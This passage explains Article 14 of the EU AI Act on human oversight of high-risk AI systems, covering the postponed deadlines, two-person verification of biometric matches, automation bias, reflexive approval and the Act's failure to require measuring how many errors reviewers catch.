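Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Among other things, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override it, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Most coding agents fall outside this rule, but it would generally cover an agent that assesses whether people can repay a loan.

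These duties don't apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review reports the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a security camera to a list of wanted people. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This requirement does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law.

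If two people each independently catch half of the false matches, together they catch three-quarters, but they still catch only half if the second person just accepts the first one's answer. Becker and colleagues report mixed results from experiments in which two people searched the same images for rare targets, so even a separate second check may help less than this calculation suggests.

Having a person who approves everything by reflex would probably not satisfy Article 14 if the system's design makes reflexive approval likely. The law requires a system that people can oversee effectively, and a provider would struggle to claim this of one that shows the same approval box 300 times a day. If the system is well designed and one reviewer ignores it, the fault may lie more with the organisation using it, because the Act separately requires that organisation to assign oversight to people with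 the necessary competence, training and authority.

Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who had heard about security problems with agents were no more careful than the others. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a 2022 study by Green that compared 41 government oversight policies with research on how people use computers. Green concluded that people generally couldn't do what the policies required.

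Article 14 doesn't set the share of errors an overseer must catch, or require anyone to measure it. Hsu and colleagues similarly criticise the Act for requiring human oversight but leaving the reliability of a deployed agent unmeasured. This gives companies a reason not to test their reviewers, because planted tests may produce written proof that the reviewers miss most dangers. A company that never tests has only a log of approvals. Regulators could remove this advantage by asking every company for its test results.
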